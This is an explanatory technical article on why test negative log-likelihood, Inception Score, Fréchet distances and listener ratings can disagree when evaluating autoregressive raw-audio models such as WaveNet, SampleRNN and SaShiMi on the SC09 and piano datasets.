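# Why likelihood and perceptual quality metrics can disagree when evaluating autoregressive generative audio models

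## Raw-audio models and the four ways of scoring them

An autoregressive audio model is a neural network that produces a recording one number at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to each possible value of the next number, based on all the numbers before it, and a program draws one value at random according to those probabilities. Researchers have trained such models on speech and piano music since 2016. They score the models in four ways, which do not always rank the same model first: measuring how well the models predict real recordings, running a classifier on the recordings they generate, measuring a statistical distance between generated and real recordings, and asking people to listen.

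### Sound as a list of numbers

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a digital recorder measures that voltage at regular intervals. Each measurement is an amplitude, positive or negative, and the sequence of amplitudes is the waveform, or raw audio. The sampling rate is the number of measurements per second, usually 16,000 (16 kHz) in this line of research, so one minute of sound is a list of 960,000 numbers.

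Each number on the list is an audio sample. The term is ambiguous because "sampling" also means drawing an output from a probability model and, among musicians, reusing part of someone's recording, as Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) warn in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*. Many papers also call a whole generated recording a "sample", but "clip" is clearer.

A single audio sample is much shorter than anything a listener would notice. The musical note A above middle C vibrates 440 times a second, so at 16 kHz one vibration spans more than 36 samples. Mehri, Kumar and colleagues (2016) estimate in *SampleRNN* that an average spoken word spans about 6,000 samples. A model of raw audio therefore has to predict the next 1/16,000 of a second accurately and also keep track of a word or melody that lasts for thousands of samples.

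Recorders usually store each amplitude as a 16-bit integer, so a model that gives every possible level its own probability would need 65,536 outputs at each step. Some professional recordings use 24 bits, which allows 16.7 million levels. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026) estimate in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* that the output layer alone would then need roughly 12 billion parameters. Most raw-audio modelers avoid this problem by first rounding each amplitude to one of 256 levels, which fit in 8 bits, a step called quantization.

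Linear quantization spaces the 256 levels evenly between the lowest and highest amplitude. Mu-law quantization, which comes from telephony, packs them more tightly near zero, where quiet sounds lie. It first bends the amplitude scale with the function

$$f(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\,\frac{\ln(1+\mu|x|)}{\ln(1+\mu)}, \qquad \mu = 255,$$

where $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and then rounds the result to evenly spaced levels. Take an amplitude of 0.01, one percent of full scale. The function maps it to about 0.23, so roughly 29 of the 128 positive steps cover the range from 0 to 0.01. Linear quantization spends little more than one step on the same range. The loud end pays for this: amplitudes between 0.5 and 1 get about 16 steps under mu-law and 64 under linear.

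van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016), in *WaveNet*, found that mu-law reconstructed the original signal much better than linear rounding did, and that speech in particular sounded very similar afterwards. Mehri's group used linear quantization, and noticed to their surprise that going from 16 bits down to 8 made training easier while the generated clips stayed free of artifacts. Eight bits at 16 kHz is still rough by commercial standards, and Long and colleagues point out that hardly anyone distributes audio at that quality.

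### Predicting the next audio sample

Write a clip as $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$, with $T = 16{,}000$ for one second at 16 kHz. An autoregressive model expresses the probability of the whole clip as a product:

$$p(x) = p(x_1) \times p(x_2 \mid x_1) \times p(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) \times \cdots \times p(x_T \mid \text{all earlier audio samples}).$$

The equation is an identity, so it holds exactly for any distribution over sequences, but the network only approximates each factor on the right. For 8-bit audio, its output at step $t$ is a list of 256 probabilities that add up to one. These can form a distribution of any shape, such as two separate peaks with nothing between them. This flexibility seems to matter in practice. When Mehri and colleagues had their model output a mixture of bell curves over unrounded amplitudes instead, the clips it generated were close to random noise.

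During training, the network receives the true earlier audio samples at every position in a recorded clip, and an optimizer adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the level that actually came next. Because the whole recording is known in advance, a convolutional network such as WaveNet can predict all 16,000 positions in parallel.

To generate audio, the program draws a value from the model's output, appends it to the input, and runs the model again to draw the next value. A one-second clip takes 16,000 draws and a 16-second piano clip takes 256,000, each of which depends on all the earlier ones. The model therefore predicts from real recordings during training (teacher forcing) but from its own earlier output during generation (free-running generation).

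Because of this product form, anyone with the trained model can compute the exact probability of a recording outside its training set by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each audio sample in turn. This probability is the model's likelihood for the recording, and computing it requires no listener or second network.

### The models that recur

The two oldest autoregressive raw-audio models, SampleRNN and WaveNet, date from 2016. SampleRNN stacks recurrent networks, which carry a running summary of the past from step to step, and runs them at different speeds. The upper networks process longer stretches of sound at a coarser resolution, and the lowest module predicts individual audio samples. WaveNet, from Google DeepMind, uses convolutions that take input only from the past. The gaps between their inputs double from one layer to the next, so a modest number of layers can cover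 thousands of earlier audio samples.

*It's Raw! Audio Generation with State-Space Models* (Goel, Gu and colleagues, 2022) introduced SaShiMi, whose state-space layers compute a linear recurrence that can run as one long convolution during training and step by step during generation. Its deeper layers work on a pooled, and therefore shorter, version of the sequence. In the paper's piano experiments, SaShiMi trained on stretches of 128,000 audio samples, compared with about 4,000 for WaveNet.

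Mamba is a general-purpose sequence model that also handles text and DNA. The current input controls how much of the past its state-space layers keep, and the audio version puts these layers into SaShiMi's pooled layout. *Linear RNNs for autoregressive generation of long music samples* (Szewczyk, Gallo Fernández and Townsend, 2025) presents HarmonicRNN, which keeps the pooling but uses a different gated linear recurrence. Its innermost level processes a sequence 160 times shorter than the waveform, and the model can train on a full minute of sound at once.

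Two models that are not autoregressive often appear beside these in comparisons. *Adversarial Audio Synthesis* (Donahue, McAuley and Puckette, 2018) introduced one of them, WaveGAN, a generative adversarial network. One network turns a short random vector into 16,384 audio samples in a single pass, and a second network helps train it by comparing its output with real recordings. WaveGAN does not give the probability of a particular recording.

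DiffWave (Kong, Ping and colleagues, 2020) is a diffusion model. It starts from white noise the length of the clip and removes the noise over a fixed number of steps (200 in the spoken-digit experiments), revising the whole clip at each step. It defines a probability for each recording, but this takes too much computation to calculate exactly, so Kong and colleagues trained the model on a variant of a lower bound instead. Neither WaveGAN nor DiffWave therefore provides an exact likelihood to compare with those of the autoregressive models.

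DiffWave's denoising network is based on WaveNet's design, and Goel and colleagues also tried SaShiMi in place of that network. "SaShiMi" alone means the autoregressive model, and "DiffWave with SaShiMi" means the diffusion model.

Most current music systems don't model raw waveforms directly. They first compress sound into a much shorter sequence and generate that. MusicGen, one of the systems Modrzejewski and colleagues examine, predicts 200 tokens for each second of music, which its decoder turns into 32,000 audio samples. Long and colleagues describe waveform models as largely out of favor for generation but still promising for lossless compression, where a better likelihood directly gives a smaller file. Waveform models also have an advantage for studying evaluation because they assign probabilities to the signal people hear, apart from the rounding to 8 bits, with no separately trained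 decoder in between.

### Spoken digits and piano music

Most of the results on these models come from three small public datasets. SC09 contains one-second recordings of the English words "zero" to "nine", taken from a larger collection described in *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018). Warden asked volunteers to read words off a web page into their phone or laptop microphones, wherever they were, and used a program to keep the loudest second of each recording. Donahue and colleagues selected and named the digit subset, with the handwritten digits of the MNIST image dataset in mind. Any English speaker can judge whether a generated digit is intelligible, which was a large part of the appeal. But the recordings vary in speaker, microphone, background noise and when the word begins, and a model without labels has to learn all of that variation at once.

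Published descriptions of SC09 give different sizes for it. Donahue and colleagues count 1,850 training clips per digit, or 5.3 hours in total. Kong and colleagues count 31,158 training clips from 2,032 speakers, or 8.7 hours, and the SaShiMi paper gives both durations in different places. The most likely explanation is that Speech Commands came out in two versions. Warden's counts for the second version total 38,908 digit recordings, and Kong and colleagues' 31,158 clips are almost exactly 80 percent of that, a normal share for a training set.

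The other two datasets are solo piano. Mehri and colleagues built the Beethoven dataset from about ten hours of public recordings of all 32 Beethoven sonatas, cut into eight-second pieces. YouTubeMix is four hours of piano music from YouTube, with better recording quality. Goel and colleagues trained on eight-second clips of it, and Szewczyk and colleagues used one-minute clips. To match earlier work, both groups used mu-law quantization for SC09 and YouTubeMix and linear quantization for Beethoven.

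Piano music differs from spoken digits in two ways that affect scoring. Music can go on indefinitely, while a spoken digit ends within a second, so a model can generate piano clips longer than any it trained on. The piano recordings also have no class labels, whereas the digits fall into ten classes that a classifier can learn to tell apart.

### Four families of measure

Test negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how well a model predicts what comes next in real recordings that it did not see in training. It is the average number of bits per audio sample that the model needs to encode those recordings, so lower is better. The test uses no generated audio and works only for models whose likelihood can be computed.

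The remaining measures use generated clips, so they apply to WaveGAN and DiffWave as readily as to WaveNet. The Inception Score (IS), named after the image classifier its inventors used, is calculated from a classifier's outputs. On SC09, these are ten numbers per clip, one for each digit. The score rises when the classifier is confident about each clip and when the digits appear about equally often, so it measures both whether the clips are recognizable as digits and whether the model produces all ten.

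Fréchet distances compare embeddings of generated and real audio. An embedding is the vector of features that a trained network computes for a clip before producing its output. In the DiffWave experiments, it was 1,024 numbers from the same digit classifier that supplied the ten outputs for the Inception Score. The evaluator computes embeddings for a set of generated clips and a set of real ones, fits a Gaussian to each set, and measures the distance between the two Gaussians. This distance is called the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) when the network is the digit classifier, and the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) when it is a general audio network. FAD needs no classes, so it also works for piano music. Both measure how closely the generated clips, as a collection, resemble the real ones in the features that the network computes.

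Listeners' ratings are the most direct measure of perceptual quality. People rate clips, usually from 1 to 5, and the average is the mean opinion score (MOS). Some researchers instead use software that predicts these ratings. The meaning of a score depends on what listeners are asked to judge. For piano clips, Goel and colleagues asked separately about fidelity, meaning how clear the audio was on a scale from a walkie-talkie to a studio system, and musicality, meaning how far the clip sounded like real and consistent piano music. For spoken digits, they asked about sound quality, intelligibility and speaker diversity.

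Two models can score almost the same on one of these measures and very differently on another. When Szewczyk and colleagues changed only the pooling in HarmonicRNN, its test NLL on spoken digits barely changed, but the FID and Inception Score of the digits it generated changed greatly.

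## Test negative log-likelihood and when two values can be compared

An evaluator computes test NLL by looking up the probability that the model gave to each audio sample in the test recordings and averaging the negative logarithms:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

With base-2 logarithms, negative log-likelihood is measured in bits. A model that spread its probability evenly over 256 levels would score 8 bits, and one that always gave the correct level a probability of one half would score 1 bit. SaShiMi's original score on the spoken digits of SC09 is 1.891 bits, as uncertain as a choice among about 3.7 equally likely levels.

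Deep-learning software usually computes the same quantity with natural logarithms, which gives a value in nats. Multiplying by ln 2 converts bits to nats, so 1.891 bits is 1.311 nats. *Mamba* (2023) reports its piano results in bits per byte, which differ from the usual training loss by this factor.

### Entropy plus avoidable error

Let $P$ be the true distribution of recordings and $Q$ the model's distribution. For any clip, $-\log_2 Q(x) = -\log_2 P(x) + \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$. Averaging both sides over real clips gives

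$$\mathbb{E}_P[-\log_2 Q(x)] = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

The first term, the entropy, is the unpredictability of the recordings, and no model can remove it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, is never negative and is zero only if the model matches the true distribution exactly. Dividing everything by $T$ gives bits per audio sample.

Suppose the next audio sample is equally likely to be level 130 or level 131, and can be nothing else. The entropy is 1 bit. A model that gives each of these levels a probability of one quarter, and the other half to levels that never occur, has an NLL of 2 bits, made up of 1 bit of entropy and 1 bit of divergence. The NLL is an average over real recordings only, so misplaced probability raises it only by lowering the probability of real audio. A model can therefore have a good NLL and still generate mostly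 bad clips.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) applies the same split of loss into entropy and divergence at every position in a sequence. If training succeeds, the divergence at each position shrinks toward zero and the loss approaches the entropy from above.

Nobody knows the true distribution of spoken digits or piano recordings, so its entropy is also unknown. Every test NLL is an upper bound on that entropy, apart from the sampling error of a finite test set. Szewczyk and colleagues reached 1.848 bits on SC09, so the entropy of that data is probably no higher, but it could be much lower.

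A single NLL value therefore doesn't show how close a model is to the best possible score, because the entropy of the data is unknown. On SC09, WaveNet scored 1.925 bits, 0.034 more than SaShiMi. If the entropy were 1.84 bits, SaShiMi would have removed 40 percent of WaveNet's avoidable error. If it were 1 bit, the same improvement would be less than 4 percent. The 0.034 gap is still meaningful, because when two models are tested on the same recordings, the entropy cancels and leaves the difference between their divergences from the data distribution.

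One way to estimate the entropy is to train models with increasing computation and see where the loss levels off. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) does this by fitting a curve with a constant term, the "irreducible loss". This constant estimates the entropy only under assumptions about what would happen with infinite data and computation. Each kind of data also needs its own fit.

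### The score as a file size

A clip's NLL in bits is also about the size of the clip after lossless compression with arithmetic coding. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into one slice per possible level, each as wide as the probability the model gives that level. It keeps the slice for the level that occurred, divides that slice in the same way for the next audio sample, and so on. The final slice is as wide as the probability of the whole clip, so the coder needs about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits to write down a number inside it. A decoder with the same model repeats the divisions to recover the clip exactly.

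Long and colleagues calculate the compression rate from the loss by dividing $b$, the number of bits used to store each audio sample, by the NLL. With SaShiMi's NLL of 1.891 bits per audio sample, a one-second digit takes 16,000 × 1.891 = 30,256 bits, compared with 128,000 bits uncompressed. WaveNet's NLL is 0.034 bits per audio sample higher, which adds 544 bits, or 68 bytes, to each clip.

Those 544 bits are less than 2 percent of the file, but they mean that SaShiMi gives a typical test clip about $2^{544}$, or $10^{164}$, times the probability that WaveNet gives it. Both figures describe the same gap, and neither measures how different the two models' generated clips sound.

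### Bit depth and quantization

Two NLLs are comparable only if the models predict the same numbers, and rounding the audio to a different set of levels changes those numbers. Once the levels are close together, splitting each one in two adds about one bit per value to the NLL, because the model must also predict which half the value falls in, and the two halves are almost equally likely.

Long and colleagues provide the best current figures for this. Their method, Trilobyte, splits each audio sample into bytes and predicts one byte at a time, so the output layer needs only 256 entries at any bit depth. They compared it with FLAC, the standard lossless audio format. The table converts some of their compression rates to bits per audio sample.

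| Recordings | Bit depth | Sampling rate | Trilobyte | FLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC09 (digits) | 8 | 16 kHz | 3.85 | 8.42 |
| Beethoven (piano) | 8 | 16 kHz | 1.01 | 4.73 |
| YouTubeMix (piano) | 8 | 16 kHz | 1.93 | 5.06 |
| LibriSpeech (read speech) | 16 | 16 kHz | 7.58 | 9.20 |
| VCTK (read speech) | 16 | 48 kHz | 6.02 | 6.90 |
| Commercial music | 16 | 44.1 kHz | 8.60 | 9.20 |
| Commercial music | 24 | 44.1 kHz | 16.2 | 14.7 |

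Averaged over datasets, the language models' compression rate was 217 percent better than FLAC's at 8 bits, 18 percent better at 16 bits, and 9 percent worse at 24 bits. Long and colleagues suggest that the lowest bits of 24-bit recordings are largely imperceptible noise, for which FLAC's simple coding may already be close to optimal.

They also trained a single model that can compress the same commercial music at any of the three depths. Its rates work out to 2.4 bits per audio sample at 8-bit depth, 9.0 at 16-bit and 16.1 at 24-bit. Each additional 8 bits of depth added about 7 bits per sample to the rate, close to the one-for-one rule. At high bit depths, most of the NLL comes from fine detail that the model can barely predict, whether or not anyone can hear it.

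Two values in bits per byte can come from audio of different bit depths. For 8-bit audio, bits per byte and bits per audio sample are the same, and Goel and colleagues use the two interchangeably. In *MEGABYTE* (2023), a model trained on about 18,000 hours of 16-bit audio reached 3.477 bits per byte. Each 16-bit sample takes two bytes, so this equals about 6.95 bits per audio sample, which is the figure to compare with other 16-bit results.

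Two values at the same bit depth must also use the same quantization scheme to be comparable. Near zero, the steps of 8-bit mu-law are about 46 times narrower than those of 8-bit linear quantization. A very quiet passage may therefore round to a constant under linear quantization, which a model can predict with a negative log-likelihood near zero, but vary over many levels under mu-law. SaShiMi scores 0.946 bits on Beethoven, which uses linear quantization, and 1.294 bits on YouTubeMix, which uses mu-law, so the two scores can't show which piano music is more predictable.

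### Sampling rate, test recordings and extra inputs

A higher sampling rate puts audio samples closer together in time, so each one is easier to predict from the one before. In the table, VCTK takes fewer bits per sample than LibriSpeech. But it has three times as many samples per second, so a second of speech takes about 289,000 bits, compared with 121,000 for LibriSpeech. Bits per second would be a fairer unit, though the VCTK recordings also contain high frequencies that the LibriSpeech recordings lack.

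Both models have to be tested on the same recordings, because otherwise the entropy doesn't cancel. Even two held-out parts of one dataset can give noticeably different values. A version of SampleRNN that Mehri and colleagues trained on a single voice actor's speech scored 1.369 bits on the validation recordings and 1.392 on the test recordings. This difference of 0.023 is two thirds of the SC09 gap between SaShiMi and WaveNet, though some of the difference may come from tuning on the validation set. Small test sets make the problem worse. Goel and colleagues tested on 6 percent of the four-hour YouTubeMix track, about 14 minutes of music.

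Giving a model extra information $C$ about a clip lowers the entropy, and therefore the best possible score, from $H(X)$ to $H(X \mid C)$. The size of the drop depends on how much $C$ reveals about the clip. Telling a model which of the ten digits is spoken can lower the best possible score by at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits per clip on average, or 0.0002 bits per audio sample, which would be too small to show up in published NLLs. A spectrogram, which charts how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, reveals far more. Vocoders, which turn spectrograms into waveforms, therefore have an easier prediction task than SaShiMi or WaveNet in the SC09 experiments, where the models receive no spectrogram.

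### How much of the past the model sees

Computing an NLL also requires choosing how to split the test recordings. Goel and colleagues split them into non-overlapping chunks of the same length as the training chunks, ran the model on each chunk separately, and averaged the results. The model carries nothing over from the previous chunk, so it predicts the first audio samples of each chunk with almost no context. More context never raises an ideal predictor's average NLL, because conditioning on more data never increases entropy.

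Goel and colleagues measured the effect of chunk length by training SaShiMi on the Beethoven recordings with four chunk lengths. They used fewer chunks per training step as the chunks got longer, so that each step always covered 8 seconds of audio.

| | 1-second chunks | 2-second chunks | 4-second chunks | 8-second chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks per training step | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| NLL after 200,000 steps | 1.364 | 1.229 | 1.120 | 1.007 |
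| NLL after 10 hours of training | 1.433 | 1.298 | 1.234 | 1.095 |

Lengthening the chunks from 1 second to 8 lowered the NLL by 0.357 bits, more than ten times the SC09 gap between SaShiMi and WaveNet. Poor predictions at the start of each chunk can't explain all of this. If the only effect were a fixed number of extra bits at the start of each chunk, each doubling of the length would help half as much as the previous one, but the gains after 200,000 steps were 0.135, 0.109 and 0.113 bits. SaShiMi seems to have learned to use several seconds of past audio, although the experiment changed the training and test lengths together, so it can't separate the effect of training on longer chunks from the effect of having more context during the test.

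Training sequence length matters for recurrent networks too. SampleRNN's validation NLL on speech fell from 1.575 to 1.364 when Mehri and colleagues backpropagated errors through 512 audio samples instead of 32 during training. In *Mamba*, both Mamba and a SaShiMi baseline kept improving on YouTubeMix as training sequences grew from half a second to a minute, with total computation held fixed.

The test procedure can change the score even when the model stays the same. Predictions at the start of each chunk are poor because they have little context, and one remedy is to overlap the chunks and count only the predictions that have enough. *MEGABYTE* combined this with a second trick, rerunning the model at shifted positions, and lowered its best model's score on a collection of old books from 0.908 to 0.875 bits per byte with no further training. The same tricks, though tested there on text,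 could also make an audio model's score look better.

Chunk length also complicates the newest piano results. Szewczyk and colleagues report 0.915 bits for HarmonicRNN on Beethoven, better than SaShiMi's 0.946, both with 8-second chunks. On YouTubeMix they report 1.324 for HarmonicRNN, worse than SaShiMi's 1.294, but HarmonicRNN trained on one-minute sequences and SaShiMi on 8-second ones. The longer context should have helped HarmonicRNN. Its worse score could come from the architecture, the difficulty of training on a million audio samples at once, or other differences in training, and we can't separate these causes with this comparison.

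### Why densities need noise

Some audio models output a probability density over continuous amplitudes, such as a bell curve, instead of a probability for each of 256 levels. A density can be larger than 1, so its negative logarithm can be negative. Mehri and colleagues obtained an NLL of −2.782 for the bell-curve version of SampleRNN, whose clips were close to random noise, and 1.392 for the version with 256 levels. *WaveFlow* (2019) reports a log-likelihood of 5.059, where higher is better, for a WaveNet with a bell-curve output that also received a spectrogram. That value can be used to rank models within the same experiment, but it can't be compared with an NLL from SC09.

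An NLL computed from a density depends partly on the unit of amplitude, so rescaling the audio can lower it without improving the model. On a scale from −1 to 1, each of 256 evenly spaced levels is 1/128 wide. Densities on this scale are 128 times larger than on a scale where each level is 1 wide, so the NLL is 7 bits per sample lower.

Digital recordings cause a worse problem because their samples take only certain exact values, and a continuous model can put a narrow spike of probability density on each one. Halving the width of the spikes doubles their height, which lowers the negative log-likelihood by one bit per audio sample. A model can repeat this without limit, so *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) points out that the likelihood can become arbitrarily high, even on test data.

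The standard solution is to add random noise that fills the gaps between levels, which researchers call dequantization. Number the levels with integers, so that each is 1 wide, and let $y = x + u$, where each component of $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. If the model's density is $q$, the probability it implies for the original clip is the total density over the small cube of noisy versions of that clip:

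$$Q(x) = \int_{[0,1)^T} q(x+u)\,du.$$

The uniform noise has density 1 inside the cube, so the average log-density on noisy data is

$$\sum_x P(x)\int_{[0,1)^T} \log_2 q(x+u)\,du \;\le\; \sum_x P(x)\log_2 \int_{[0,1)^T} q(x+u)\,du \;=\; \sum_x P(x)\log_2 Q(x).$$

The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. The NLL on noisy data is therefore an upper bound on the discrete NLL, and a spike no longer helps because the noise almost always lands beside it. The two are equal only if the density is flat within every cube. For example, if a model puts a density of 1.5 on one half of a level and 0.5 on the other half, the level has a probability of 1 and a discrete NLL of 0, but the average NLL on noisy data is 0.21 bits. Continuous models thus score slightly worse than they should, which is a much safer error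 than the unlimited improvement that spikes allow without noise.

Yoon, Lee and colleagues (2020) brought this technique from images to audio in *Audio Dequantization for High Fidelity Audio Generation in Flow-based Neural Vocoder*. Uniform noise requires integer levels, so they first reduced the audio to 8-bit mu-law. They also tried a second network that learns what noise to add. This still gives a valid bound if the evaluator subtracts the log-density of the noise. One variant adds the average of ten uniform draws. That average clusters around 0.5 and isn't uniform, so the derivation above doesn't cover this variant. The team judged their models by sound quality, not likelihood. Listeners rated the version with learned noise 3.27 out of 5, against 2.90 for the model without added noise.

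### Codec tokens, bounds and models without a likelihood

Music systems that predict codec tokens, the compressed units described earlier, also have an NLL, but it measures something else. *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (2022), the paper that introduced the EnCodec codec, includes a small language model that predicts the tokens and so compresses them further. The loss of such a model is the code length of the tokens and not of the waveform. If the encoder turns a waveform $x$ into tokens $z$, then

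$$-\log_2 P(x) = -\log_2 P(z) - \log_2 P(x \mid z),$$

and the token loss covers only the first term on the right. The second term is the cost of everything the codec threw away. A codec that mapped every recording to the same token would allow a perfect token loss of zero and would be useless.

Codecs differ in how many tokens they use, how many values each token can take, and what they discard. The DAC codec in Lee, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), *Training-Efficient Text-to-Music Generation with State-Space Modeling*, represents each short frame of sound with nine tokens, with later tokens correcting errors left by earlier ones. At about 86 frames per second, that is roughly 770 tokens per second, compared with 200 for MusicGen. Converting both losses to bits per second would put them in the same unit but would not account for the sound each codec discards. Even when two models use the same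 codec, their losses are comparable only if they predict the same tokens. One of Lee and colleagues' systems uses its language model only for the first token of each frame and leaves the other eight to a diffusion model.

Text doesn't have this problem, because text can be recovered exactly from its tokens and researchers can convert any token loss to bits per character. For audio, the missing term is large. Long and colleagues tried to build lossless compressors by storing DAC or EnCodec tokens together with the difference between the decoded sound and the original. On 16-bit music, DAC's output differed from the original by 1,604 amplitude levels on average, while FLAC's internal prediction differed by 156. The DAC version compressed the music by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.8 for FLAC, and the EnCodec version made the files larger.

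Diffusion models such as DiffWave give only a lower bound on the log-likelihood, which is an upper bound on the NLL, because an exact calculation would have to sum over every path from noise to the clip. If this upper bound is below an autoregressive model's exact NLL, the diffusion model predicts better, but if it is above, either model could have the lower NLL.

WaveGAN has no usable likelihood. It generates every clip from a short random vector, so its possible outputs form a thin surface in the space of all waveforms, and a new real recording will almost certainly lie off that surface. For image models with the same problem, some researchers have placed a small Gaussian on each of many generated images and measured the likelihood of real images under the resulting mixture. Theis and colleagues showed that this estimate can rank a simple model above the true distribution. On handwritten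 digits, images from the true distribution scored 243 nats, while those from a simple clustering method scored 313, where higher is better.

### One baseline, two results

Even when the data and the units match, an NLL describes one training run of one implementation. Mehri and colleagues reported 1.464 bits for WaveNet on the Beethoven dataset. Goel and colleagues trained their own WaveNet on the same dataset and got 1.032 bits.

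| Model and who trained it | Final NLL | NLL after 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| WaveNet, Mehri and colleagues | 1.464 | – |
| SampleRNN, Mehri and colleagues | 1.076 | – |
| SampleRNN, Goel and colleagues | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| WaveNet, Goel and colleagues | 1.032 | 1.352 |
| SaShiMi, Goel and colleagues | 0.946 | 1.095 |

The difference of 0.432 bits between the two WaveNets is five times SaShiMi's lead over the better one. It also reverses a ranking, since WaveNet scored clearly worse than SampleRNN in 2016 but better in 2022. Mehri and colleagues had warned that something like this might happen. The original WaveNet paper left out details of the architecture and settings, so Mehri's team chose their own, fitted the model onto a single graphics card and trained it for about a week.

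The two versions had very similar reported architectures, each with four blocks of ten layers, 64 channels in each convolution, and a receptive field of about 4,092 audio samples. Differences in training are therefore the most likely cause. Mehri and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed at 0.0001 on this dataset, while Goel and colleagues started at 0.001 and lowered the rate whenever progress stalled. The two groups may also have tested on slightly different recordings, since Goel and colleagues reconstructed the earlier split from published code.

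Training time also affects the comparison. After 10 hours, the newer WaveNet was at 1.352 bits, well behind SampleRNN, and it overtook SampleRNN only with longer training.

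## Why good likelihood and good clips do not imply each other

Even when two models have passed all of these checks, so their NLLs are comparable, the one with the lower NLL may not generate better clips. Theis and colleagues used two simple constructions to show that neither a good NLL nor good clips implies the other. They wrote about images, but the argument is stronger for audio, because a one-second clip contains 16,000 numbers, while a 32-by-32-pixel color image contains only 3,072.

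### A good score with 99 bad clips in 100

Take a good model with distribution $p$ and a bad one, $q$, that outputs white noise. A combined model generates each clip with $p$ one time in a hundred and with $q$ the rest of the time:

$$m(x) = 0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x).$$

Neither term can be negative, so $m(x)$ is at least $0.01\,p(x)$. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 m(x) \le -\log_2 p(x) + \log_2 100.$$

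The combined model therefore needs at most 6.64 bits more than the good model to encode any clip, however bad $q$ is. Over 16,000 audio samples, that is 0.0004 bits per sample. If $p$ is SaShiMi and $q$ generates pure noise, 99 in 100 of the combined model's clips are noise, but its NLL on SC09 rises only from 1.891 to at most 1.8914, still well below WaveNet's 1.925.

The penalty is a fixed number of bits per clip, whereas the differences between real models grow with the length of the clip. SaShiMi's log-likelihood is 544 bits per clip higher than WaveNet's, so we could lower SaShiMi's share of the mixture from 1 percent to $2^{-544}$ and the mixture would still score no worse than WaveNet. In practice, that mixture would never generate a digit.

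The mixture can predict well and generate badly because its predictions adapt to the audio so far. Its prediction for the next audio sample is a weighted average of the predictions of $p$ and $q$, and Bayes' rule updates the weights after every audio sample. On real speech, SaShiMi uses about 1.9 bits per audio sample and the white-noise model uses 8, so each audio sample multiplies the odds in SaShiMi's favor by about 69. The odds start at 1 to 99 and pass 3,000 to 1 after three audio samples, so the noise model loses almost all its weight within a fifth of a millisecond. During generation, the first few values nearly always come from the noise model, and the same updating then makes the rest of the clip almost certain to be noise.

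Theis and colleagues use this updating to defend likelihood as a measure. The mixture would still fill in missing pixels, remove noise and classify images well, because in those tasks it starts from real data. It would also compress audio losslessly almost exactly as well as SaShiMi.

### Perfect clips with a terrible score

The other construction is a lookup table. It stores $N$ training clips, picks one at random and adds a little Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\varepsilon$ to each audio sample:

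$$q(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal{N}(x;\,x_n,\,\varepsilon^2 I).$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, every output sounds like a real recording, because it is one. But the table gives almost no probability to recordings it hasn't stored. For a new clip that differs from the nearest stored clip by $d$ levels (root mean square), the NLL per audio sample is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi\varepsilon^2) + \frac{d^2}{2\varepsilon^2\ln 2}.$$

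If the noise has a standard deviation $\varepsilon$ of one level out of 256 and the nearest stored clip is 10 levels away, the NLL is about 73 bits per audio sample, compared with 8 for a model that assigns equal probability to every level. Halving $\varepsilon$ roughly quadruples the NLL.

If the lookup table replaces the white noise in the mixture, 99 clips in 100 are near-copies of real recordings, and the NLL still rises by at most 6.64 bits per clip, or 0.0004 bits per audio sample. Any model can be modified this way to produce almost perfect clips, and neither its NLL nor listeners' ratings of single clips would reveal the copying.

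Researchers often check for copying by showing each output beside the nearest training example. This check is weak because a small shift can change which example is nearest. In one of Theis and colleagues' examples, shifting an image by two pixels was enough. Distances between waveforms are also sensitive to small shifts. Delaying a 440 Hz tone by 18 audio samples, about a thousandth of a second, lines up its peaks with the original's troughs.

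### Missing real audio costs more than generating unreal audio

Maximum likelihood training minimizes the KL divergence from the true distribution $P$ to the model's distribution $Q$, which averages over real clips only. The reverse KL divergence swaps $P$ and $Q$, so it averages over the clips the model generates.

Two generators of spoken digits could be flawed in different ways. Half of the first generator's clips are perfect and cover all ten digits, but the other half are noise of a kind that never occurs in the data. The second generator produces only perfect clips, but none of them contains a digit above four.

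| Generator | Data to model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ | Model to data, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$ |
|---|---|---|
| All ten digits, half the clips noise | 1 bit per clip | infinite |
| Perfect clips, digits zero to four only | infinite | 1 bit per clip |

A listener who hears one clip at a time would prefer the generator with five digits, but the noisy one has the higher likelihood by an infinite margin. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same asymmetry for text, where training forces the model to cover its corpus but doesn't prevent it from spreading probability beyond it. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) argues that generators meant to produce realistic output should minimize the reverse divergence instead. Doing so requires the true probability of each generated clip, which nobody knows.

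The choice between the two divergences matters only when the model is too simple to match the data exactly. Otherwise, both reach zero at the same point. Theis and colleagues fitted a single round Gaussian to data from a mixture of several Gaussians by separately minimizing KL divergence, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and Jensen–Shannon divergence. MMD compares the average features of two sets of points. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to the training objective of generative adversarial networks (GANs), averages the KL divergences from the data and from the model to an equal mixture of both. Minimizing MMD or Jensen–Shannon divergence gave a Gaussian that fitted one cluster well and ignored the rest, while minimizing KL divergence gave a wide one that covered all the data and a lot of empty space.

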